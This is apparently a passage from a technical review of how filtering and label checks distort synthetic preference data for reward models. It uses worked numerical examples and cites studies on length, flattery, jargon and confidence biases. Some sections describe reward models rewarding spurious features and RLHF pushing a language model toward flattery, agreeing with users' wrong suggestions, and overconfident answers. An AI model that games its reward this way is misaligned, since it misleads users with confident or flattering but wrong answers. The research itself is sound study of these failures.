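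The argument is even stronger for ties under unrelated questions, where both answers are useless. If the baseline strongly prefers one of them, it is probably rewarding length, polish or some other spurious feature, and the tie label corrects that.

Liu and colleagues report that their full method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. They don't report results for a model trained without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

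### Why wrong labels survive

The filter keeps a pair when the baseline prefers the rejected response, whether the baseline or the label is wrong. Liu and colleagues ran little risk of keeping mislabeled pairs this way, because an answer to the question is nearly always better than an answer to a different question. The labels on Crome's edits are less certain, because they depend on whether the rewriting model made the response better or worse as instructed.

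To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose 10% of 10,000 preference pairs have wrong labels. The baseline is confident (a probability of at least 0.8) in the truly better response in 60% of pairs and in the truly worse one in 5%. It is uncertain about the remaining 35%. These shares are the same for correctly and wrongly labelled pairs.

| Baseline's prediction | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Filter |
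|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the chosen response | 5,400 | 50 | 0.9% | Drops |
| Uncertain | 3,150 | 350 | 10% | Keeps |
| Confident in the rejected response | 450 | 600 | 57% | Keeps |
| All pairs kept | 3,600 | 950 | 21% | |

The filter removes 60% of the correctly labeled pairs but only 5% of the mislabeled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 21%. For comparison, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly reversing about 16% of labels halved the average score margin of one small reward model.

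A better baseline would increase the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs. If it were confident in the truly better response in 90% of pairs and in the worse one in 1%, the filter would keep 900 correctly labeled pairs and 990 mislabeled ones, so more than half of the remaining labels would be wrong.

The filter can undo most of the benefit of a label check. The judge in the earlier example caught 70% of wrong labels and rejected 10% of correct ones, which reduced the error share from 10% to 3.6%. Applied to these 10,000 pairs, it leaves 8,100 good and 300 bad. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the baseline's confidence, the filter then keeps 3,240 of the good pairs and 285 of the bad, which raises the error share to 8.1%. The judge divides the ratio of wrong to right labels by 3, and the filter then multiplies it by about 2.4.

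The order of the two steps affects how much computation they take but not which pairs remain, provided each step evaluates every pair independently of the others. Srivastava and colleagues describe the order differently in two appendices. One places verification before the confidence filter, and the other places further quality checks after the filter.

A fluency check that passes correctly and wrongly labelled pairs at the same rate leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, at 21% without the judge and 8.1% with it. A builder who added more such checks could call the data more thoroughly verified, but it would have just as many wrong labels per thousand pairs.

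Filtering raises the share of false ties in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ties are false because one response really is better. If the baseline strongly prefers one response in 20% of the true ties and 70% of the false ones, the filter keeps 190 true ties and 35 false ones, so the false share rises from 5% to 16%. Ties made by paraphrasing are more prone to this than ties made by swapping the question.

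When people disagree, filtering with even a perfect baseline can leave only pairs that favor the minority preference. Suppose 100 people each judge one of 100 similar pairs, and 85 prefer the first type of response. A baseline that has learned this exactly gives that type a probability of 0.85. The filter then drops the 85 pairs with the majority verdict and keeps the 15 with the opposite verdict. Crome's unfiltered original pairs soften this effect, but synthetic pairs outnumber them by about 2.5 to 1 in the final set.

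### The same signal used in reverse

Other methods treat a reward model's disagreement with a label as a sign that the label may be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the labels in several open preference datasets with an independent reward model's scores and finds that a non-negligible share disagree in most task categories. It recommends filtering by reward to remove noisy or redundant pairs.

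*RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that gives less weight to labels it estimates to be unreliable. In one example, the task was to output a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen response gave the correct number, followed by a long series of unrelated problems and explanations, some of them wrong. The method's confidence in that label was about 0.037. If a baseline gave this chosen response a similarly low probability, Crome's filter would keep the pair for training at full weight.

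In the hypothetical dataset, keeping only the pairs where the baseline confidently supports the label would leave 5,400 correctly labelled pairs and 50 mislabelled ones, an error rate of only 0.9%. But the baseline already ranks all 5,450 of these pairs as labelled, and the filter would remove the 450 correctly labelled pairs that could have corrected the baseline's confident mistakes.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) keeps examples in which the model strongly prefers either response, and uses that preference as the label regardless of the original one. It measures coverage (the share of examples kept) and the accuracy of the new labels. In the hypothetical case, coverage would be 65% and accuracy about 92%. Reporting both is good practice for any filter, because a builder can usually raise one by lowering the other.

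In the table above, the pairs where the baseline is confident in the rejected response contain both the most valuable corrections and the highest share of errors. There are only 1,050 of these pairs, so a builder could compromise by sending them to people or a stronger judge and keeping the uncertain pairs without an extra check. If the check removes 90% of the wrong labels among the 1,050 and 10% of the correct ones, the whole set has 3,555 good pairs and 410 bad. The error share is then 10% instead of 21%, and 405 of the 450 corrections survive.

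The uncertain pairs may need more care than the example implies, because it assumes the same error rate at every level of difficulty, whereas real errors tend to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement about labels. Liu and colleagues also mention that the creators of their source dataset had deleted pairs with similar scores because they considered them more likely to be mislabelled. The final training set used by Liu and colleagues therefore combines original data with close pairs removed and synthetic data with easy pairs filtered out.

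### A bias made entirely of correct labels

Filtering can also distort a dataset even when every remaining label is correct. For example, a dataset might have 2,000 correctly labelled pairs, with the longer response better in 1,000 and the shorter one better in the other 1,000, so length doesn't predict the label. A judge biased toward longer responses confirms 95% of the labels in the first group and 70% in the second. Removing the other pairs leaves 950 in which the longer response is better and 700 in which the shorter one is.

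Now suppose a reward model has length as its only feature and can add a fixed bonus b for the longer response. Training fits the data best when σ(b) equals the share of pairs won by the longer response, which is now 950/1,650, or 58%. Solving for b gives

b = ln(950/700) = 0.31

Before filtering, the bonus would have been ln(1,000/1,000) = 0. Someone who read all 1,650 surviving pairs would find no mistakes, because the bias comes from the 350 correct pairs that the judge rejected.

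Real datasets can start with a larger imbalance. In Liu and colleagues' original data, the chosen response was longer in around 60% of pairs, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.41. After they added and filtered the synthetic pairs, the lengths were much more balanced. They rightly measured this on the final training set, since the lengths in the unfiltered pairs would not have shown the filter's effect.

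Each successive filter adds the logarithm of the ratio between its two pass rates to the bonus. If a naturalness judge later passes 98% of the pairs won by the longer response and 90% of the others, it adds ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.09, and the total becomes 0.39. Neither pass rate would look alarming in a dataset's documentation, and reporting only the 94% average would hide the difference. Making a judge stricter can also increase the bias. If the first judge instead confirmed 80% and 40%, the bonus from that judge alone would be ln(0.80/0.40) = 0.69.

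A builder can remove this imbalance by dropping 250 of the 950 pairs at random, or by weighting each of the 950 by 700/950. Either correction balances only length. If the pairs the judge rejected also tended to contain direct answers without a polite introduction, balancing length won't necessarily restore those answers.

### When the rewritten text wins too often

Crome's mix of upgrades and degradations keeps the rewriting model's style from predicting the label, but only if equal numbers of both kinds of pair remain after filtering. A fluency filter can easily remove more degradations than upgrades. Degradations that target clarity are meant to be harder to follow, so they are more likely to exceed a perplexity limit or be judged badly written.

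Suppose a dataset has 5,000 upgrades, in which the rewritten text is chosen, and 5,000 degradations, in which it is rejected. If the fluency filter removes 4% of the upgrades and 20% of the degradations, 4,800 upgrades and 4,000 degradations remain. A reward model that can recognise the rewriting model's style can then lower its training loss by rewarding that style, and the corresponding bonus is ln(4,800/4,000) = 0.18. The fluency gaps of the two kinds of pair also no longer cancel out.

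The confidence filter may have a larger effect because it removes more pairs. It is often easier to make a response clearly worse than clearly better, so the degradations may be easier for the baseline to rank. If the baseline is already confident in the label for 40% of the remaining upgrades and 70% of the remaining degradations, the filter removes those pairs and leaves 2,880 upgrades and 1,200 degradations. The rewritten text then wins in 71% of pairs, and the bonus rises to 0.88.

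These rates are invented, and a baseline that gave the rewriting model's style low scores could reverse the imbalance. But Srivastava and colleagues describe the filter as a way to find informative examples, and the two kinds of edit may not be equally informative for the same baseline. To preserve the balance, a builder can set a quota for each kind after filtering, or keep an upgrade only together with a degradation on the same quality.

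### Filters that never see the label

Because a fluency filter doesn't use the label, it can't change how likely the label is to favour A for any particular pair of texts A and B:

P(A chosen | prompt, A, B, pair passes) = P(A chosen | prompt, A, B)

A label check can make a preference look stronger than it is. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the data contains 60 labels for A and 40 for B. A judge that favours A passes 90% of the labels for A and 30% of the labels for B. That leaves 54 labels for A and 12 for B, so A now appears to win 82% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the best-fitting score gap between A and B rises from 0.41 to 1.50.

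A filter that ignores the label can still do harm by changing the mix of pairs, because a reward model that relies on simple features learns from averages over that mix. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs about code and 1,000 from ordinary conversation. The longer response wins 40% of the code pairs and 60% of the conversation pairs, so length doesn't predict the label overall. If a perplexity filter drops 80% of the code pairs, whatever their labels, 200 remain, and the longer response wins 80 of them. It now wins 680 of the 1,200 remaining pairs, or 57%. The filter didn't select for length, and the win rates within each type stayed the same, but the new mix creates a length bonus of 0.27 in log-odds.

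A flexible enough reward model with enough data could learn separate rules for code and conversation, and would then be unaffected. But few code examples remain, so the reward model may well apply what it learned from conversation to code.

Filtering causes a similar problem for dialects and second-language English. Suppose a perplexity limit rejects 10% of good responses in a dialect and 2% of those in standard English. Both responses in a pair must pass, so if the failures are independent, 81% of the dialect pairs survive, compared with 96% of the standard ones. The filter can also remove pairs that contain one response of each kind, whether the dialect response won or lost. It therefore removes many of the examples that show when a dialect response is better, though it doesn't directly teach the reward model to score dialect lower. If a judge biased against the dialect then checks the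 labels, it will remove more pairs in which the dialect response won than pairs in which it lost.

### Selecting by score margin

Some builders score both responses and select pairs by the difference, called the margin. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how large the margin should be. They had Llama 3.1 70B score responses from 0 to 9, then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on sets of 30,000 pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 gave the best results, averaging 1.29 points more across the benchmarks than pairs with a margin of 1, and 5.42 more than pairs with a margin of 4 or above.

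Like the argument for the confidence filter, this suggests that very clear pairs teach little. But He and colleagues would drop the closest pairs, while Crome's filter keeps them. A margin rule can't select pairs whose labels contradict the score, because the labels come from that same score. It therefore avoids the concentration of errors shown in the table above, but it never corrects the scoring model.

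Some of the penalty for large margins may come from poor responses and not from the margin itself. On a scale that ends at 9, a margin of at least 4 means the rejected response scored 5 or less. He and colleagues found that, with the distribution of margins held constant, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better than pairs where it scored 6 or less. When they added their rules to a pipeline one at a time, selecting moderate margins raised the average by 0.45 points, from 42.15 to 42.60, and the next step, requiring higher scores, added 1.36.

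Their experiments also show that benchmark scores can fall when the source of a response predicts its label. In their mixed dataset, half of the responses came from the model being trained and half from other models. When all the chosen responses came from the model itself and all the rejected ones from other models, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the sources reversed, it fell to 15.9, slightly below the model's 16.9 before this training.

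He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial signs of the source instead of quality. A reward model could do the same if filtering left mostly upgrades, with the rewriting model's text on the chosen side. They also attribute the collapse in the reversed setup to DPO, which lowers the probability of the model's own outputs when these are always rejected. That mechanism doesn't apply to reward models, so the smaller drop is more relevant to them.

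### Selecting what a language model finds unlikely

Fluency filters usually favour text to which a language model assigns a high probability. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *DEFT* that a selection rule that tends to favour low-probability text worked much better. They give each token a weight equal to its frequency across all chosen responses minus its frequency across all rejected ones. For each response, they then use a language model to compute the average log-probability of every token in the model's vocabulary over the response's positions. They call the weighted sum of these averages the distribution reward.

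For example, suppose only two tokens have weights that matter, 0.002 and −0.001. If their average log-probabilities are −6 and −9, the distribution reward is −0.012 + 0.009 = −0.003. If the averages are −4 and −12, the reward is −0.008 + 0.012 = 0.004. Zhu and colleagues keep the examples with the lowest rewards, because on those examples the model has not yet learned to favour the tokens typical of chosen responses. Keeping only 5% of the data cut training time from almost 49 hours to just over 3.

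They compared this rule with selecting the same amount of data by high likelihood, which keeps the most predictable data. A separate reward model scored the trained models' outputs from 0 to 100. With DPO, the scores were 72.7 for the distribution reward, 64.3 for high likelihood and 70.6 for the full dataset. With PRO, another training method, they were 71.9, 62.7 and 69.7. Selecting by high likelihood was therefore clearly worse than training on the full dataset.

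This doesn't mean builders should abandon perplexity limits. Keeping the most likely 5% of a dataset is far more drastic than dropping the least likely 2%, and Zhu and colleagues worked with human-labelled responses, where gibberish is presumably rare. Their distribution reward also differs from the likelihood of the text because it uses the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, not only for the tokens in the response. But text in a style that is unusual for the model may well have both a low distribution reward and a high perplexity, so a strict fluency filter could remove some of the examples that DEFT would select.

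If chosen responses contain more list markers than rejected ones, the token weights for those markers are positive whether or not lists make the responses better, so the rule can select pairs for a spurious feature. All the training in these experiments used DPO or PRO, so the benefit for reward models remains untested.

### What a biased verifier does over many rounds

Filtering once can shift a dataset, and the shift can grow if each new model produces data for the next. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this process for linear regression in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their setup, an outcome y depends on known inputs x through unknown weights θ*, plus random noise, and the aim is to estimate θ*.

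Their verifier, which can be a person or a model, has its own idea of the weights, θc. It accepts a data point if the outcome is close enough to what θc predicts:

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input vector, σc allows for noise, and r sets how strict the verifier is. With a smaller r, the verifier accepts fewer outcomes. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias, which Yi and colleagues assume is no larger than r. In each round, the current model generates outcomes, the verifier accepts or rejects them, and a new model is fitted to only the accepted points.

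After one round of filtering, the new estimate can be better than the original, even if the verifier is somewhat biased. Filtering removes outcomes that random error has pushed too far away, which makes the estimate more stable but also pulls it towards θc. The round helps if the gain in stability is larger than the added bias and enough data passes the filter.

If the amount of accepted data keeps growing over many rounds, the estimate converges to θc, whatever the true weights are. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

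A one-dimensional example shows why early results can mislead. Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 9.2 and the verifier's value is 11. Ignoring noise, suppose also that each round moves the estimate a fifth of the remaining distance to 11. The next three estimates are 9.56, 9.85 and 10.08, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The error then grows, because the fourth estimate is 10.26, and after ten rounds it is larger than at the start. Someone who stopped testing after round three would conclude that the verifier was working well.

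Yi and colleagues found similar patterns outside linear regression. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, each time keeping the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. Quality improved quickly and then levelled off. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or declined. They attribute the plateau partly to the verifier rejecting too many images of the digits that were harder to generate, much as filtering can remove code or dialect from a preference dataset.

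The result only partly applies to preference data. A preference label is a choice between two responses, not a noisy number, and there may be no single set of true weights when people disagree. The convergence result also requires many rounds in which newly accepted synthetic data replaces all other data. Crome filters once and keeps its original pairs, so the one-round trade-off is the closer comparison.

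The long-run result is more relevant to a builder who uses each reward model to label new pairs, filters them with the same judge every round and trains the next reward model on the approved pairs. That loop is likely to drift towards the judge's preferences, including its bias towards longer responses, and raising the judge's threshold won't prevent this. Crome's confidence filter falls outside the theory because it discards the pairs on which the baseline and the label agree. Each repetition of that filter would again favour mislabelled pairs that the current baseline ranks correctly, though it would not pull the reward model towards the baseline.

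## What undetected errors teach a reward model

Some wrong labels and flawed edits will survive every check described so far. The harm they do depends on how many there are, but even more on whether they correlate with a feature, such as length. Random errors weaken the preferences that a reward model learns, while correlated errors train it to reward that feature.

### Random errors and systematic errors

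Suppose people prefer one kind of response to another 90% of the time, and a faulty script reverses 10% of the labels at random. The preferred kind now wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pairs. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits the data best when σ(Δ) equals that share, so the score gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The gap is almost a third smaller, but the better kind of response still scores higher. In general, if the script reverses a share ε of the labels, a true preference p appears in the data as

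p′ = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

As long as ε is below one half, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p. Even the 21% error rate left by the confidence filter in the earlier example would only reduce a 90% preference to 73%, with a score gap of 1.00, if the errors were random.

Random errors still do some damage because, like false ties, they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. Reversing 10% of the labels cuts the gap for a 99% preference from 4.60 to 2.11, but the gap for a 60% preference only from 0.41 to 0.32. If the 99% preference is for a correct drug dose and the 60% preference is for a neater layout, the errors reduce the dose's weight from about eleven times the layout's to six and a half times.

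Now suppose the errors depend on length. In half of the pairs the better response is the longer one, and 98% of these labels are right. In the other half the better response is the shorter one, and only 80% of the labels are right, because a length-biased judge let more of the wrong ones through. Overall, 11% of the labels are wrong. If the reward model can give one weight q to quality and another weight b to being longer, the best fit satisfies

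q + b = ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89

q − b = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

The solution is q = 2.64 and b = 1.25. The table compares this with a dataset that has the same number of wrong labels spread evenly over both halves.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly favour the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 11% | 11% |
| Weight on quality | 2.09 | 2.64 |
| Bonus for the longer response | 0 | 1.25 |
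| Better response's lead when it is shorter | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| Its lead when it is shorter and only a third as much better | 0.70 | −0.37 |

In the last row, the biased reward model gives the worse response the higher score. It correctly ranks pairs like those in the training data because their quality difference is large enough to outweigh the bonus. A test on similar pairs would therefore show perfect rankings.

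Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the length bonus, because the weights depend on the shares of correct labels, not on the number of pairs. Increasing the number of pairs in each half from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the bonus from about 0.12 to about 0.012, which only makes the estimate of an unwarranted bonus more precise.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse this problem for human raters. They propose that long periods of stressful work may shift raters' preferences, for example towards responses that offer immediate emotional validation. This is a hypothesis, and the numbers they use to illustrate it aren't measurements. The algebra, however, holds for any source of labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the preference in the whole dataset is

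p̄ = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the preference without the shift. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even preference becomes 53%, which gives the favoured response a lead of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. A judge that labels 30% of a dataset and favours longer responses by 10 percentage points more than people do would have the same effect.

RLHF can magnify a lead as small as 0.12. It usually penalises moving away from the original language model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, an extra lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ) in the ideal solution. At λ = 0.1 the factor is 3.3, and at λ = 0.05 it is 11.

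Raters who share working conditions may also make the same errors. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. The effective number of independent raters is then

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, but not larger. The extreme case is a single judge that labels a whole dataset, since running it on more pairs provides no independent evidence about its preferences.

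### How a slight imbalance becomes a firm preference

The study of flattery, fluff and fog shows how strongly existing reward models favour some of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the controlled pairs described earlier to measure how often a model preferred the version that was longer or had more list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also measured miscalibration, their term for how often the model's choice differed from that of the human majority.

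The reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases. For example, they chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People often prefer lists too, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. But across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how the difference in each feature between two responses correlates with which one is chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this compares the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs. People leaned slightly against these features, while the reward model clearly favoured them.

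The imbalance in the training data can be much smaller than the preference it produces. In the sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. On its own, that share would justify a bonus of only ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. But selection takes the response with the highest score, so a bonus of 0.18 decides every choice between two otherwise equal responses. The controlled pairs come close to this case, as does best-of-N selection when many candidates are about equally good.

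The study doesn't prove that the imbalances caused the preferences. All four reward models were trained on the same collection, with no comparison model trained on a balanced version. The underlying language models may already have favoured jargon, or jargon may correlate with another, unmeasured feature.

LLM judges had some of the same preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded, chose the more flattering response in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people did so in about half. If a judge with an 80% preference labeled pairs that differed only in flattery, a reward model trained on those labels would learn a flattery bonus of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, although people's choices supported no bonus.

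### Correcting a bias with synthetic pairs

Synthetic pairs can also reduce these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and left the chosen response unchanged. They then continued training the reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers.

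Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied widely by feature:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
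| List structure | +4.7 |

With only 100 questions per feature, the two increases could be partly due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often.

The way the pairs were built makes overcorrection likely, because the feature is on the losing side in every new pair. The label on each new pair is probably right, since the rejected response was already the worse one. But suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one response has a list, and the response with the list wins 655 of them. Adding 1,000 pairs in which it always loses lowers its share of wins from 65.5% to 33%. A reward model that looked only at lists would go from a bonus of 0.64 to a penalty of 0.72, even if every new label were correct. GPT-4o's phrasing also loses in every new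 pair, whereas Crome's mix of upgrades and degradations puts the rewriting model's phrasing on both sides.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared training on synthetic edits with two other ways of making a reward model less biased. For the synthetic option, they created pairs with edited attributes, mixed them with ordinary data and continued training five reward models on the mix. They also trained the same models with a method based on RRM, which pairs responses with unrelated prompts.

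BiasReducer corrects a reward model while leaving most of it unchanged. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector, then multiplies each number in that vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. BiasReducer finds a direction in the vectors that correlates with an attribute such as length, and changes the weights so that the score depends less on that direction. For each new dataset, it chooses which attributes to correct from the responses and their scores, without preference labels.

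The table gives average accuracy over the five reward models before any correction, and the average gain from each method in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Training on synthetic edits | RRM-based training | BiasReducer, several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | +2.0 | +4.2 | +8.3 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | +4.2 | +4.8 | +18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | +3.5 | +4.6 | +6.9 |

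Training on synthetic edits helped on average, but less than the alternatives. One reward model, InternLM2-7B, lost 0.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 2.5 on Arena-StyleConflict. The comparison is not neutral, because Liu and colleagues designed both the winning method and the synthetic pairs it beat. Those pairs are also not Crome's. The benchmarks concentrate on cases where superficial features mislead a reward model, and the best method raised average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict to only 50.8%, about chance.

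BiasReducer uses synthetic rewrites to learn which direction in the vectors corresponds to greater length, rather than as extra preference pairs. It does this by comparing longer and shorter versions of responses. With such rewrites, an edit moved the measured attribute in the expected direction in 99% of cases, compared with 75% without them. The training also sets aside changes that the rewriting model makes in every rewrite, so that they don't count as part of any one attribute. Controlled edits can therefore be useful even when training directly on them brings modest gains.

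### Old and new biases in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have curated data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined how well this has worked in five open reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, and the other four were newer models at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

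The length test used school maths questions, whose answers can be short or long and still be correct. Each question had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded correct answer (477). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was its ordinary length but usually chose correctly when that answer was padded, so it was relying on length. Several newer models did the opposite and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues point out that these models learned from data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and conclude that such efforts can create a bias against them.

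The reward models also penalised doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every reward model preferred the one stated without hesitation. A language model trained with these scores would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it was wrong.

The test for agreement with the user added a suggested answer to each question. It used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. The error rate ranged from 24% for the best model to 63% for DeBERTa, and one of the newer models reached 58%.

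Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlate with how closely a response matches some language models' styles, which bears directly on synthetic data. They took 4,800 responses from a dataset that draws on 24 language models. To estimate how closely each response matched the style of each of ten reference models, they measured how probable it was under that model compared with the others. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual styles.

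They suggest that reward models may pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. This is the risk described earlier for datasets where one model's rewrites are mostly on the chosen side. The experiment didn't vary the training data, so it doesn't test this explanation. Some of the correlation could also reflect quality, if responses that match a certain model's style are better for other reasons.

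A bias can sometimes be removed after training. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the vectors for, say, padded and concise answers, and subtracted that direction from every vector before scoring. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and position. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to no lower than 69.3%.

The method didn't solve the problem of agreement with the user, because making the reward models less likely to agree with wrong suggestions also made them less likely to agree with right ones, or had other drawbacks. The researchers also don't expect such a simple correction to work for the preference for certain models' styles, since style is closely tied to content. A builder therefore can't assume that every bias in the training data will be easy to repair later.

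### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even a correction that works as intended can make a language model worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used RLHF to train a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with one of the newer reward models from the tests above. To counter length bias, they subtracted a per-token penalty from each response's reward. They tried no penalty and two penalty strengths, and ran each setting four times.

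| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. The penalty shortened responses, as planned, but the language model's stated confidence also rose, its accuracy fell, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers might be wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-RLHF levels, so the penalty caused them to change.

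A likely reason is that hedging takes words. The strongest penalty subtracts 8 points per 100 tokens, so leaving out a ten-token expression of doubt raises the score by 0.8 points. The reward model may add to this if it gives higher scores to confident answers even without the penalty, as in the tests above. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards another feature that raises the score.

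The penalty could also have lowered accuracy directly, regardless of the confidence bias, because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, which suggests that the model hadn't simply lost knowledge. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

The experiment changed the reward, not the preference data, but balancing a dataset by length carries a similar risk. If confidence still predicts the label after balancing, the reward model can keep rewarding it. Flattery may also be connected to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for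 differences between models and prompts. Favouring short responses might therefore also favour flattery, although the penalty had no clear effect on flattery in the RLHF experiment.

The usual tests can miss such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction meant to make reward scores independent of length. Across all answers to all prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was larger than their original bias. On maths questions, the correction lowered one model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

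They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always detect the problem. The proof describes four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, which differ only in the language model that RLHF starts from. The correction improves the final model in two cases, but in one of those it also shifts another spurious feature. In the other two it doesn't help, either because training exploits another feature or because the correction removes something useful. Any score calculated on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of the responses.

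The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. But Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough evidence to rule such cases out. Twelve of the works measured an improvement in the responses that the trained or selected model produced, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features.

Rankings on test data also don't show how large the score gaps are. Halving every score leaves the rankings the same, but in RLHF it has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the original model. Random label errors shrink the gaps, which can weaken RLHF without affecting ranking accuracy.

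### What Crome's results do and don't support

Crome's results show that imperfectly checked synthetic data can still produce a better reward model. The table gives percentage accuracy for Srivastava and colleagues' best setting in the 2025 version. In that setting, they trained Gemma 2 9B to compare two responses directly instead of scoring them one at a time.

| Test | Original data only | RRM | Crome |
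|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

These are averages over three training runs, and Crome's RewardBench average varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so chance can't explain the lead. Over 90% of the lead over RRM comes from safety and reasoning. The lead was smaller in other settings. With a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model, Crome led RRM by 2.0 points on average but scored 3.3 points lower on hard chat. With Qwen2.5 7B in the direct-comparison setting, it led by 1.1 points.

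The improvement carried over to best-of-N selection. When each reward model picked one of 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 has biases, but Crome also selected better responses than either baseline on maths problems, where answers are either right or wrong.

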